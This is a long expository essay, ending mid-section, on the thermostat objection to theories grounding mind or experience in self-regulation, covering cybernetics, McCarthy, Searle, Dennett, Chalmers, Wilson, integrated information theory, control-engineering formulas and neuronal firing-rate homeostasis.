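# The Thermostat Objection to Homeostatic Criteria for Mind and Experience

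## The objection and the argument behind it

The thermostat objection is an argument in the philosophy of mind against theories on which a thing has a mind, or has experiences, because it regulates itself. A living body keeps its temperature and blood sugar near certain values, and each of its cells keeps its own chemistry steady. Proponents of these theories look for the basis of the mind in this activity. The objector answers that a thermostat also keeps a temperature near a certain value but has no mind, so self-regulation cannot be what gives a thing a mind.

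Whether the argument works depends on what "self-regulation" means. The term covers the loop that corrects errors, the origin of the target value, what the system stands to lose if the loop fails, the layering of loops, and the material that does the regulating. A thermostat shares some of these features with a nerve cell but not others.

### Feedback, set points and homeostasis

In a house with central heating, someone sets a dial to 20 degrees. A thermometer measures the air temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the setting. When the room is too cold, the thermostat switches on the boiler, which warms the air until it reaches 20 degrees. In *Homeostasis*, the physiologist Billman (2020) divides any such loop into four parts: the controlled variable (the air temperature), a sensor (the thermometer), a comparator (the thermostat) and an effector (the boiler). Engineers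 use the term "controller" for the part that turns the error, the difference between the reading and the setting, into a correction.

This is negative feedback, in which a deviation from a reference value causes a change that reduces the deviation. Billman tests for it by labelling each link in the loop as direct (more leads to more) or inverse (more leads to less). The loop corrects errors only if the number of inverse links is odd. In the house, warmer air gives a higher reading, a higher reading gives less heating, and less heating gives cooler air. Only the middle link is inverse, so the loop corrects errors. If an installer swaps the wires so that a high reading turns the boiler on, no link is inverse and the room keeps getting hotter.

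A regulated quantity's set point is the value it returns to after a disturbance. A thermostat stores its set point on a dial, but a system can have a set point without storing it. Billman's oldest example is a third-century BC water clock by Ktesibios of Alexandria, which needed a constant water level to keep time. A float closed the inlet valve as the water rose and opened it again as the water fell. The level settled where the float shut the valve, and no part of the clock recorded the right height.

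Homeostasis is the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions within the range it needs to live. The physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word in 1926, using the Greek for "similar" rather than "same" because the conditions vary. By his figures, human body temperature moves between 36.3 and 37.3°C over a normal day, while a sustained temperature of 42 or 43°C is dangerous because proteins in the nerve cells coagulate. When body temperature rises, blood vessels near the skin relax and sweating starts; when it falls, the vessels tighten and shivering may follow.

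The comparison with a thermostat is not something philosophers dreamed up to embarrass biologists. Physiologists used it themselves. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Situating homeostasis in organisms*, describe a 1965 model by H. T. Hammel of how the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, controls body temperature:

R − R₀ = α(T − T_set)

Here R is the body's regulated metabolic level, R₀ its resting level, T the temperature of the hypothalamus, T_set the set point, and α a constant that determines how strongly the body responds. The response is proportional to the error. With different labels, the same equation describes a room heater whose output varies with how cold the room is.

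Bechtel and Bich think the idea of regulation lost part of its original meaning. Claude Bernard, and later Cannon, used it for everything an organism does to keep its tissues working. The cyberneticists, who from the 1940s studied control in animals and machines together, narrowed it to negative feedback around a set point. A thermostat has negative feedback, so it is fully homeostatic in the narrower sense, but not in the older one, because there is no organism whose life the room's temperature serves.

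Neurons also regulate themselves, including their own activity. When a lasting disturbance raises or lowers a neuron's average firing rate, the rate slowly returns to its earlier level, a process neuroscientists call firing-rate homeostasis.

### Who holds that regulation matters, and why

A homeostatic criterion is any claim that self-regulation of some specified kind is necessary or sufficient for mind or experience. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) surveys such claims in a framework for assessing whether AI systems are conscious. Arthur Reber and colleagues make one of the bolder claims, that every cell is sentient, so that a bacterium swimming toward glucose feels the glucose as good. The philosopher Thomas Fuchs argues that the regulatory processes that keep an organism alive are a sufficient basis for self-awareness. The neuroscientists Antonio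 Damasio, Mark Solms and Anil Seth make more guarded claims that feeling arises from the brain's regulation of the body.

One motive behind these views concerns value. Hunger and suffocation feel bad, and they accompany states that threaten the organism's survival. As Chandaria and colleagues describe the proponents' reasoning, nothing matters to a system with nothing at stake, and if nothing matters to a system, there is nothing it is like to be that system.

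The other motive is dissatisfaction with functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states are causally organised and not on its material. Its best-known version is computational functionalism, which Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, define as the thesis that abstract computational structure determines mental states, whatever physical thing realises it. They reject this thesis because, they argue, which computation a physical object performs depends on an observer's choices about what to count as a state and where to draw the system's boundary, whereas an experience occurs however anyone describes it. They look to metabolism instead, because an organism digests, repairs itself and stays warm whether or not anyone interprets it as doing so.

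Still, a homeostatic criterion can be functionalist. Chandaria and colleagues call this family of views organismic functionalism, because the functions in question might be possible in things nobody would call biological.

### The torpedo of 1943

The classic comparison of organisms with feedback machines dates from the Second World War, when engineers were building weapons that steered themselves. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defended the notion of purpose, which scientists distrusted because it seemed to require the future to cause the past. They proposed to study any object, living or not, only by its inputs and outputs, and classified behaviour by a series of divisions.

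Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as when someone throws a stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour involves feedback when the remaining distance from the goal continuously corrects it. A snake's strike involves no feedback because it is too fast to be corrected. Feedback behaviour may also be predictive, as when a cat runs to where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba just follows the source.

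Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that only some machines have purposes. A roulette wheel is designed to behave without purpose. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its hands do not move toward any final condition. A gun can be fired at a target or at random, and it works the same way in both cases. They called a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful" because signals from the target keep correcting its course until it arrives.

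Rosenblueth and colleagues also applied the idea of feedback to medicine. A light-seeking machine with badly damped feedback overshoots, overcorrects, overshoots further and finally misses. Patients with damage to the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, do much the same when they lift a glass of water. The hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in voluntary movement. They concluded that machines and organisms show the same broad classes of behaviour, and that no difference in kind had yet appeared.

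"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines purpose in a way that both a target-seeking torpedo and a thermostat satisfy, though it never claims that a torpedo has a mind. Anyone who argues from regulation to mind then has to explain why the argument does not apply to the thermostat. The paper also uses "intrinsically" in a weaker sense than later philosophers do, to mean that goal-seeking shows up in how the torpedo moves and not only in how its owner uses it. Philosophers now usually reserve intrinsic purpose for a goal that a thing has of itself, whatever anyone else wants from it. They call a purpose derived if a thing has it only because a designer or user does. By that standard the torpedo's purpose looks derived, an objection that the philosopher Hans Jonas was making against the cyberneticists by 1953.

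### The objection in three premises

Written out, the objection is a set of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. Anything that regulates in way K has a mind.
2. A thermostat regulates in way K.
3. A thermostat has no mind.

K stands for whatever kind of regulation a given theorist picks. The version about consciousness replaces "has a mind" with "has experiences". The objector accepts 2 and 3 and so rejects 1. The argument is valid, so a defender of regulation has three ways to respond.

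One response is to deny premise 3 and accept that the thermostat has a very simple mind. The computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs to thermostats, and the philosopher David Chalmers treated thermostat experience as a reasonable possibility. Most people in the debate reject this response, treat premise 3 as settled, and test theories against it. Chandaria and colleagues built a model that combines 37 indicators of consciousness into a single probability. They charitably credited a thermostat with two of the indicators, including "homeostatic regulation of some kind", and the model returned 0.000. They present this as a check that the model gives sensible results. If it had returned 0.6, they would presumably have looked for a fault in the model, so the 0.000 is not independent evidence that thermostats lack experience.

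A defender can also strengthen K until premise 2 is false. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025), a mathematical paper on when a regulator must contain a model of its surroundings, distinguishes "extrinsic" regulation, as when a thermostat controls a room's temperature, from "intrinsic" regulation, as when an organism controls its own. A natural first step is to make K require the intrinsic kind. This excludes the household thermostat but not a laptop that cools itself by speeding up its fan when its processor gets hot, and few people think the laptop's fan control gives it a mind. A defender can require more. For Chandaria and colleagues, the indicator proper requires a system to keep its own internal parameters within viable ranges, through processes causally integrated with its information processing and without outside infrastructure doing the job. The laptop doesn't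 meet this requirement. The two sides disagree mostly about how far K can be strengthened in this way, and with what drawbacks.

Some of the objection's force comes from a shift in the meaning of K. Premise 1 sounds plausible when K is homeostasis in Cannon's sense, which covers everything involved in staying alive, but Premise 2 is true when K is negative feedback around a set point. A defender should ask that K mean the same thing throughout the argument.

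### Sufficiency, necessity and grounding

The remaining reply is to give up premise 1, which says that K is sufficient for having a mind, and claim instead that K is necessary for having one. Only a mind without K would refute this claim. A thermostat with K and no mind is consistent with it, just as a room full of oxygen with no fire is consistent with fire needing oxygen.

Many of the best-known defenders of regulation claim only that it is necessary for consciousness, not that it is sufficient. Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, holds that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. Damasio, interviewed for Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), says that every living creature has homeostasis but that bacteria and plants, which have no nervous system, are not conscious. A thermostat that regulates without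 being conscious is therefore not a counterexample to either view.

Partial grounding is a third kind of claim, on which K is part of what a mind consists in, or part of what explains it, but other ingredients are also needed. Notes partly make up a melody, though one note is not a melody. Oest, in *Life–Mind Continuity*, separates two questions that debates about life and mind tend to conflate: which things have minds, and which properties make up having one. The distinction helps sort slogans about life and mind. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela wrote that "living systems are cognitive systems", which makes being alive sufficient for cognition. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith formulated a "weak continuity" thesis on which anything with a mind is alive but not the reverse, a claim of necessity. His "strong continuity", on which the properties characteristic of mind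 are enriched versions of those basic to life, is closest to grounding, and a thermostat does not refute it either. The thermostat does show that a grounding theorist must explain the enrichment.

Regulation might also serve merely as evidence of mind. The strength of that evidence depends on how many times more probable K is in a thing with a mind than in a thing without one. Plain negative feedback is common in things without minds, such as ovens, toilet cisterns and cruise controls, so it is almost worthless as evidence. A K that is rarer in such things would be better evidence.

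A silicon system that had K would threaten the claim that only living things can have minds, at least for anyone who believes it because living things have K. If K is all that life contributes, a non-living system with K is as good a candidate for a mind as a living one, and a defender who wants to exclude it must name something else that life supplies. Such a system would not refute the necessity of K, since it has K.

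### The dilemma and three questions

A homeostatic criterion therefore has problems whether it is weak or strong. Thermostats meet a weak criterion, while a strong one may either include some machines or just be a longer way of saying "is alive".

Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, calls the first half of the objection the overgeneration problem and extends it from thermostats to bacteria, corporations and databases. Khadangi requires a subject to be one continuing physical process that inherits the consequences of its own discriminations and cannot pass them to a replacement. A thermostat fails this test because an equivalent unit could replace it with no loss that matters to its control of the room. But a bacterium might pass, and so might an engineered controller that keeps learning. Khadangi accepts this result, conjectures that anything that passes has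 a minimal form of experience, and refuses to add a complexity threshold just to exclude simple systems. This position is consistent, but it allows minds in things that aren't alive.

The other danger is circularity. Billman quotes with approval a remark by the physiologist J. Scott Turner: "In short, homeostasis is life." If K means that, no thermostat has K, but "only things with K have minds" then means "only living things have minds", which is the claim K was supposed to support. Seth allows for "living" systems not based on carbon and sets aside the question of what would count as one, so his view also depends a good deal on a definition nobody has settled.

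Three questions help with any proposed difference between a neuron and a thermostat:

- Do all engineered controllers lack it? If some ordinary machine has it, the objector can put that machine in the thermostat's place and run the argument again.
- Could a silicon system have it? If so, the difference separates neurons from today's machines and perhaps not from tomorrow's. If not, the defender needs a reason other than that silicon is not alive.
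- Does it bear on experience? Neurons are wet and thermostats are dry, and nobody thinks that settles anything.

Requiring a system to regulate its own temperature instead of a room's doesn't answer the objection, because a laptop does that too. A criterion based on material does better at excluding machines. Rosenblueth and colleagues, though they stressed the behaviour that organisms and machines share, noted that organisms consist mainly of colloids, with large and complex protein molecules, and conduct electricity mostly by ions, while machines are mostly metal and conduct by electrons. An ordinary thermostat has no proteins, and a silicon chip could not acquire them and remain just a silicon chip. But someone still has to explain why proteins and ions should make a difference to whether there is anything it is like to be the thing they compose.

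## Accepting that thermostats have minds

Defenders of homeostatic criteria who cannot explain why proteins and ions should matter can instead deny the objection's third premise and accept that thermostats have minds. McCarthy and Chalmers both argued in this direction, McCarthy about beliefs and Chalmers about experiences, though Chalmers would not claim that thermostats think.

### Three beliefs and a goal

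In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) asked when it is right to describe a machine in mental terms. He called it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the ascription expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps someone understand, predict or repair the machine. By these criteria, ascribing beliefs to a thermostat is legitimate but not very useful, because engineers understand thermostats without mentioning beliefs. McCarthy chose the example because a thermostat is simple enough to show everything the ascription involves and, he admitted, partly to provoke.

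McCarthy's thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it as it is. He ascribed to it only three possible beliefs, one for each state (the room is too hot, too cold or OK), and one goal, that the room should be OK. On his account, it has no opinion about whether the heat is on or who won the battle of Waterloo, and no beliefs about its own beliefs. It also lacks the concept "too cold", which is our label for one of its states.

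Without some restriction, anyone could ascribe any belief to anything. McCarthy doubted that a single definition could pick out the beliefs of every possible machine from its physical state, so he proposed criteria for judging a whole set of ascribed beliefs at once. The beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change sensibly as new information comes in. The machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. A short list of beliefs is better than a long one that explains the same behaviour, so a stone gets none, because its behaviour can be explained without them. The thermostat meets these criteria, though it does no reasoning. Complexity doesn't determine whether a machine can be ascribed beliefs, since a car is more complex than a thermostat, yet it is hard to say what a car would believe.

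McCarthy gives an example from his own house in which talk of thermostats' beliefs was useful. The upstairs was too hot, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly "believed" that it was cold there or the furnace thermostat wrongly "believed" that the water was cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had "tried" to shut off the hot water and "couldn't", because a valve had stuck. The same description also applies to different thermostats, however they measure temperature.

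The philosopher John Searle thought it absurd to say that thermostats have beliefs. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he asked readers to think hard for a minute about what it would take for a "hunk of metal on the wall" to have real beliefs. Real beliefs have content that the world can match or fail to match, and people hold them strongly or weakly, nervously or dogmatically. In Searle's view, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so a theory that denies this is false. He thought such a theory also fails to explain what distinguishes minds from everything else, because if the thermostat has beliefs, so do the telephone and the adding machine.

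Searle acknowledged that he asserted his starting point without arguing for it. This is reasonable, since a theory of mind has to fit some agreed cases, but it doesn't help anyone who doubts that the thermostat is one of them.

McCarthy (1980), in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, replied that he did not, as Searle supposed, think that telephones and light switches believe things. In his view, ascribing beliefs to a system is worthwhile only when it is the best way to express what someone knows about the system, as it sometimes is with thermostats. If an adult tells a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child can work out what will happen next. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count sets with one member or none, but a number system without 0 and 1 would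 be worse.

McCarthy's account answers the charge that beliefs would be everywhere, but it does not answer Searle's deeper objection. An engineer with the wiring diagram doesn't need to ascribe beliefs to the thermostat, but a child does, so on this account whether the ascription is appropriate seems to depend on the observer. Searle held that the difference between things with minds and things without them must lie in the things themselves.

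### What the thermostat's beliefs are about

The philosopher Daniel Dennett tried to keep attributing beliefs to thermostats while making the attribution depend less on the observer. In "True Believers" he argued that to have beliefs is just to be a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts rationally on them. People choose whether to predict this way, but whether the predictions succeed is an objective fact. Dennett admitted that the method seems to work on a lectern, which stays put as it would if it believed it stood at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. He excluded the lectern because everyone already knew it would stay put, so assuming that it has beliefs adds no predictive power.

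The thermostat does a little better, but it is hard to say what its beliefs are about. Someone could disconnect the mechanism from the boiler and connect it to a water tank or a train, and it would regulate the water level or the speed just as well. Dennett concluded that one can ascribe to it at most the belief that some A is too F or too G, and no belief about heat in particular.

He then imagined improving the device step by step. It gets an eye that can spot shivering occupants and an ear so that people can tell it they are cold. It gets some geography, so that it can conclude from being in Winnipeg in December that it is probably somewhere cold. It buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without being reorganised internally. Eventually only one interpretation of its states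 is practically possible, because nobody can think of another setting in which it would work. At that point, according to Dennett, it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. He thought that the simple thermostat and a person differ only in degree, but so greatly that understanding the thermostat teaches us very little about people.

This supports a homeostatic criterion less than it may seem to, because the improved device gets its beliefs from the variety of its connections to the world. A plain thermostat that held the room to within a thousandth of a degree would regulate temperature much better without being any more of a believer.

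The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, a friendly critic of Dennett's, wanted a stricter test, which he called the unity condition. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* he considers an animal that seeks food in many ways, prompted by many sensory inputs. No single physiological explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, so "it wants food" adds something that physiological explanations leave out. A simple thermostat does badly on this test, because one mechanism explains every closing of its switch. A human body does much better, because it defends its temperature by sweating, shivering and walking into the shade. This looks like a real difference between bodies and household thermostats, but a machine with enough separate ways of keeping warm could also do well on the test.

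### From simple processing to simple experience

McCarthy deliberately ascribed mental qualities one at a time rather than as a single concept of mind, so a thermostat with three beliefs might still feel nothing. His argument therefore does not address the version of the objection about experience, which is the version Chalmers takes up.

Chalmers gives a short form of the argument in his *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* Lloyd had proposed a small artificial neural network as a model of conscious experience. Chalmers asked why the model could not be simpler still. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and if a network of five units can serve as a model, one unit should be enough to teach us something.

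He then considered the features that might rule such devices out. Consciousness does not require the ability to report experiences, he argued, since dogs and cats presumably have experiences and cannot report them. Nor does it require introspection, since people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about doing so. Complexity by itself explains nothing, because if consciousness requires it, it must make some further function possible, and nobody has identified that function. The remaining feature of a process such as colour vision is that the system makes certain distinctions and uses them to control its behaviour, which thermostats also do.

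In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers makes the argument as part of a larger theory, on which information has a physical and an experiential aspect. By information he means a state picked out from a range of possible states that differ in their effects. A thermostat has three such states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action. If all information comes with experience, each state has a corresponding simple experience. Even a comparison to black, white and grey is too rich, because it brings in the structure of a visual field. Chalmers expected the thermostat's experiences to be so simple that nothing in ours resembles them.

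To make this seem less strange, Chalmers moved down a scale from people to dogs, mice, lizards, fish and slugs, then to simple neural networks and thermostats, and asked where experience would "wink out". If it disappears among animals that still perceive a good deal, then either complex experience stops abruptly, or experience fades faster than perception does, leaving some animals with rich perception and hardly any experience. Chalmers found the first possibility unlikely and the second odd. He thought it more natural for experience to get simpler as perception does, reaching its simplest form in something that makes only one or two distinctions.

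Chalmers also argued that any cut-off would be arbitrary, because it would be strange if a system with n elements could not be conscious and one with n + 1 elements could. A vague word like "bald" allows borderline cases, but he thought it much less plausible that a system could be neither definitely conscious nor definitely not.

He denied that the thermostat is self-conscious or intelligent, and he would not say that it thinks. He suggested imagining "something like an unarticulated 'flash' of experience", without any concepts. He preferred to say that experiences are associated with the thermostat, not that the thermostat has them. He answered the objection that a thermostat isn't alive by pointing out that a disembodied silicon brain would arguably not be alive either, and he had already argued that such a brain could be conscious.

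Chalmers allowed that simple systems might have only "protophenomenal" properties, from which experience is made, and that a further restriction on the relevant kind of information might exclude thermostats altogether. He was much more confident that experience is something beyond the physical facts than that it is everywhere.

The weakest step is probably the one from slugs to thermostats. We attribute experience to mice and slugs partly because they have nervous systems and share ancestors with us. Neither is true of a thermostat, so this step differs in kind from the earlier ones. The argument about n and n + 1 elements also applies to more than thermostats. A rock that expands and contracts has information states too, and Chalmers accepted that if thermostats have experience, there is probably experience everywhere. He thought a thermostat differs from a rock mainly because we pick it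 out as an information processor, which makes it clearer which states are its own.

### Wilson's reply

Chalmers challenged anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy to explain why. In response, the philosopher Catherine Wilson (2018) argues in *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* that consciousness is an adaptation to the problems of living, so one should expect it in animals and be astonished to find it in things that have no use for it.

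Her evidence comes largely from people with impaired consciousness. After a stroke, some patients ignore everything to their left, including food and approaching cars. Patients with blindsight, who respond to things they say they can't see, can post a letter through either a horizontal slot or a vertical one, but don't know what to do when they face both at once. Wilson takes this to show that animals sometimes need consciousness in order to decide. She also lists activities that are hard to automate, such as learning a new skill or dealing with a sudden event. She hypothesizes that consciousness lets animals do these things more efficiently than an unconscious mechanism could.

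A thermostat has no such needs. It has no cerebral cortex and no mushroom bodies, the structures that insects use for learning. It does not compete to reproduce, and it does not belong to a lineage in which consciousness was an advantage. Above all, it does not move or make decisions, so it does not need a world to be present to it. "It is stuck to the wall," as Wilson puts it. She suspects for similar reasons that corals, which are fixed to the sea floor and cannot escape harm, do not feel pain.

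Being fixed to a wall cannot be the only reason to deny that a thermostat has a mind, because the target-seeking torpedo of 1943 moved freely. Wilson would have to exclude the torpedo on other grounds, presumably that it had no unified nervous system and no decisions to make about its own survival.

The harder problem is whether the usefulness of consciousness shows that only things that can use it have it. Wilson compares it with weight, which is useful to animals because it keeps them on the ground. But natural selection did not produce weight. Anything with mass has it, and selection only adjusted how heavy each species is. Someone who shares Chalmers's outlook can likewise say that selection organised experience in animals but did not create it. Wilson also considers light, which fireflies evolved the ability to produce but which stars and light bulbs produce too.

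Wilson grants that the question is a real one, and she does not rule out synthetic conscious life that copies the relevant features of animals. She argues that being able to imagine animals that converse in Flemish is no reason to think there might be any, and she thinks the same is true of conscious thermostats. This seems right, and it shows that our inability to explain consciousness does not by itself support consciousness in thermostats. But it is a weaker reply to the argument from the scale of complexity, which starts from animals that Wilson also takes to be conscious.

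### Integrated information theory and feedback

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory also attributes experience to some very simple devices, but unlike Chalmers's view, it requires feedback. The theory identifies a system's level of consciousness with a quantity called Φ (phi), the information in the system that is not in its separate parts. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, Aaronson gives a rough description of the calculation. One divides the system into two parts, A and B, and measures how much information A's outputs share with B's inputs and vice versa. One repeats this for every possible division and takes the smallest result. Aaronson adds that thermostats and photodiodes have small but nonzero values on any definition of this sort, and that Tononi cheerfully accepts that they are slightly conscious.

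Under the theory, however, whether a device has experience depends on its wiring. *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which sets out the 2014 version of the theory, describes a photodiode with two elements, a detector and an output. Light switches the detector and the detector switches the output, but the output does not affect the detector. Since neither element has both its causes and its effects inside the device, the device has no experience. A photodiode whose two elements act on each other is minimally conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* gives the general rule that only systems with feedback loops can be conscious.

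In an old-fashioned household thermostat, the sensor moves the switch, but the switch affects the sensor only through the boiler and the air in the room. The box on the wall, taken alone, therefore resembles the unconscious photodiode. The loop is complete only if the boiler and the air belong to the system, so if anything here is conscious, it would seem to be the whole heating system. Under the theory, when several overlapping groups of elements have causal power over themselves, only the group with the most counts as conscious. This rule is also the theory's answer to Brette's objection, in *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, that every part of a conscious thing would be another conscious thing, so a single brain would contain infinitely many minds.

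The theory is still not homeostatic, because it requires the elements to affect one another but doesn't require the loop to correct anything. The miswired thermostat that only makes a hot room hotter also has a loop. *Making Sense of Consciousness as Integrated Information* (2018) points out that a lattice of identical logic gates could have more consciousness than a human, though such a lattice need not keep anything steady.

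On this theory, what a system does doesn't determine whether it is conscious either. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, hold that a digital computer would experience next to nothing even if it behaved exactly as we do. They also note that, for computations of limited length, engineers could replace any network that has feedback with a larger one without feedback that gives the same outputs, and that the replacement would feel nothing. So two controllers could hold a room at 20 degrees equally well even if only one of them were conscious.

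Critics take this kind of result as a reason to reject integrated information theory. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) strengthens their objection by describing pairs of systems that are the same size and do the same things, one with feedback and one without. The only mathematical difference within a pair is how binary labels are assigned to the internal states, yet one system has a positive Φ and the other has a Φ of zero. It is hard to believe that relabelling states could determine whether a system has experience. Anyone who uses the theory to argue that thermostats are conscious faces this difficulty too.

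### The cost of accepting the conclusion

Accepting that thermostats have minds saves a homeostatic criterion from the objection. If negative feedback is sufficient for a mind, the thermostat is no longer a counterexample, and neither is a laptop that cools itself or a toilet cistern. But most people who propose such a criterion want it to explain why a living body has feelings and a machine does not. A criterion that a cistern meets can't explain that difference. It also doesn't help someone like Anil Seth, who thinks that only living systems are conscious.

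A defender who fully accepts Chalmers's view faces a more serious problem, because regulation then no longer explains why anything has experiences. On his view, a thermostat has experiences because its states differ and the differences have effects. The same is true of a compact-disc player, which keeps nothing near a set point that matters to the argument. Regulation would be sufficient for experience only because any system that regulates has such states. It would not be necessary, since rocks would also have experiences associated with them.

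McCarthy and Dennett give regulation a larger role. One can sensibly ascribe a goal to the thermostat because it corrects the room's temperature. But they ascribe only a thin kind of belief to it, and neither argues that anything with such beliefs must feel something.

A defender might still distinguish organisms from thermostats by degree, saying that every regulator has a little mind and organisms have much more. Chalmers did think that experiences like ours arise only where evolution has shaped complex and coherent cognitive structures. But a body and a boiler both regulate, so regulation no longer explains the difference between them. The defender still has to say what organisms have more of that explains it, and whether a machine could have as much.

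## How a thermostat and a neuron each correct an error

The correcting loop is the most obvious place to look for something that organisms have and boilers lack. Household thermostats and neurons both restore a quantity after a disturbance, but they follow different rules. Engineers have written such rules as short formulas, which makes them fairly easy to compare.

### From switching to accumulating

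Let e be the error, which is positive when the room is too cold, and let u be the controller's output, such as the heat a boiler supplies.

An ordinary household thermostat uses on–off control:

u = u_max when e is above zero, and u = 0 when e is below zero

If the thermostat followed this rule exactly, it would switch the boiler on and off every few seconds once the room reached 20 degrees. Manufacturers therefore leave a gap between the two switching points, as in McCarthy's thermostat, and the temperature keeps drifting between 19 and 21 degrees. Suppose the boiler can keep the room 20 degrees warmer than the air outside when it runs continuously. It then runs about half the time when it is 10 degrees outside and about three-quarters of the time at 5 degrees, so the thermostat copes with colder weather only by continuing to cycle.

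Proportional control needs a heater with a variable output:

u = u₀ + Ke

Here u₀ is the output when the error is zero, and K, the gain, sets how strongly the controller responds to an error. Hammel's equation for body temperature has this form. In a room under proportional control, let u be the number of degrees by which the heater raises the room above the outside temperature. When it is 10 degrees outside, an installer sets u₀ to 10, and the room stays at exactly 20. Then the outside temperature falls to 5. With K = 4, the room settles at 19 degrees, where the error is 1 and the output is 14. It can't return to 20, because at 20 the error would be zero, the output would drop to 10 and the room would start to cool. The leftover error is 5/(1 + K) degrees. A higher gain reduces this error but never removes it, and in most real systems too high a gain causes oscillation.

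Engineers noticed this steady error early on. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Control System Design*, describe how operators dealt with it by adding an adjustable term to the output, which they called "reset" and at first set by hand. Engineers later automated the adjustment by passing the controller's output through a slow filter and adding the result back in. If b is the reset term and T the filter's time constant, then

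u = Ke + b and T db/dt = u − b

Since u − b equals Ke, the second equation becomes T db/dt = Ke. So b rises for as long as the room is too cold, falls for as long as it is too warm, and stops changing only when the error is zero. This is integral control. The general formula for an industrial controller, which Bernhardsson and Åström also give, has three terms:

u(t) = k_p e(t) + k_i ∫ e(s) ds + k_d de/dt

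The first term is proportional to the present error. The second adds up past errors, so two degrees too cold for three hours counts as six degree-hours. The third depends on how fast the error is changing, which helps damp overshoots. Controllers of this kind, usually without the third term, are by far the most common in industry.

Only the integral term can cancel a constant disturbance completely. In the cold room, the heater has to supply five extra degrees for as long as the cold lasts. A proportional term supplies extra heat only while there is an error, and a derivative term only while the error is changing. The integral term can supply it at zero error because its value depends on past errors. If the room's temperature settles, it must settle at the set point, since at any other temperature the integral would still be changing. This holds for a constant disturbance of any size, as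 long as the heater is powerful enough and the loop is stable.

### The parts of a neuron's loop

A neuron sends signals as spikes, which are electrical pulses lasting about a thousandth of a second. Its firing rate is the number of spikes per second, measured in hertz (Hz). It receives signals at synapses, its junctions with other neurons. At excitatory synapses, the transmitter glutamate makes the neuron more likely to fire, and at inhibitory synapses, the transmitter GABA usually makes it less likely to fire. The table compares the neuron's loop with two engineered ones.

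| Part | Household thermostat | Industrial integral controller | Cortical neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated quantity | Air temperature near the device | Temperature of a tank of liquid | Average firing rate, or something closely tied to it |
| Sensor | Metal strip or electronic thermometer | Electronic thermometer | Calcium inside the cell and the proteins that bind it |
| Error | Distance of the reading from the dial setting | Reading subtracted from a stored number | Imbalance between adding and removing receptors or channels |
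| Controller | A switch | A circuit or program that adds up the error | Slow chemical reactions that accumulate the imbalance |
| Actuator | Boiler | Steam valve | Glutamate receptors and ion channels |
| Disturbance | Cold weather | Colder liquid flowing in | A lasting loss or gain of input |

Each spike opens channels that let calcium into the cell, and pumps steadily remove it, so the calcium concentration follows the recent firing rate. Calcium binds to a protein called calmodulin, which activates enzymes. One of them, CaMKIV, is a leading candidate for the link between calcium and the slow changes that restore the firing rate. More firing brings in more calcium, more calcium leads to fewer glutamate receptors, and fewer receptors mean less firing. Only the second of these links is inverse, so the loop passes the test that Billman applied to the boiler.

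Strictly, a controller keeps its sensor's reading steady. The child in McCarthy's example could throw off the thermostat's reading with a candle because the thermostat regulates the temperature at its own casing. If a neuron senses its firing through calcium, it regulates calcium, and it regulates firing only as far as calcium follows firing. Raising a neuron's calcium by means other than firing should make it fire less than before.

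A cell constantly inserts receptors into its membrane and removes others, and it could add up errors this way. Suppose that insertion speeds up when calcium is low, and that removal goes on at a fixed rate however many receptors there are, because the proteins that remove them are scarce and always busy. The number of receptors then rises for as long as insertion outpaces removal, and it stops changing at only one level of calcium. The receptor count is the accumulated error. Like the water clock, the cell stores no target, but Timothy O'Leary, Eve Marder and colleagues have modeled how such a balance of rates can set one. If removal sped up in proportion to the number of receptors, each level of calcium would have its own stable receptor count, and the cell would have only proportional control.

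### Neurons in a dish

Gina Turrigiano and colleagues showed in 1998 that cortical neurons in culture adjust the strength of all their excitatory synapses together. They measured the miniature currents that a neuron receives when another cell releases a single packet of transmitter. The size of these currents indicates how strongly the synapses respond. When they blocked the cultures' activity for a long period, the miniature currents grew larger. Blocking GABA in other cultures raised firing rates at first, but over 48 hours the miniature currents shrank and firing rates returned close to those of untreated cultures. In a later, similar experiment, blocking activity for a day raised the average miniature current to about 147% of its size in untreated cultures.

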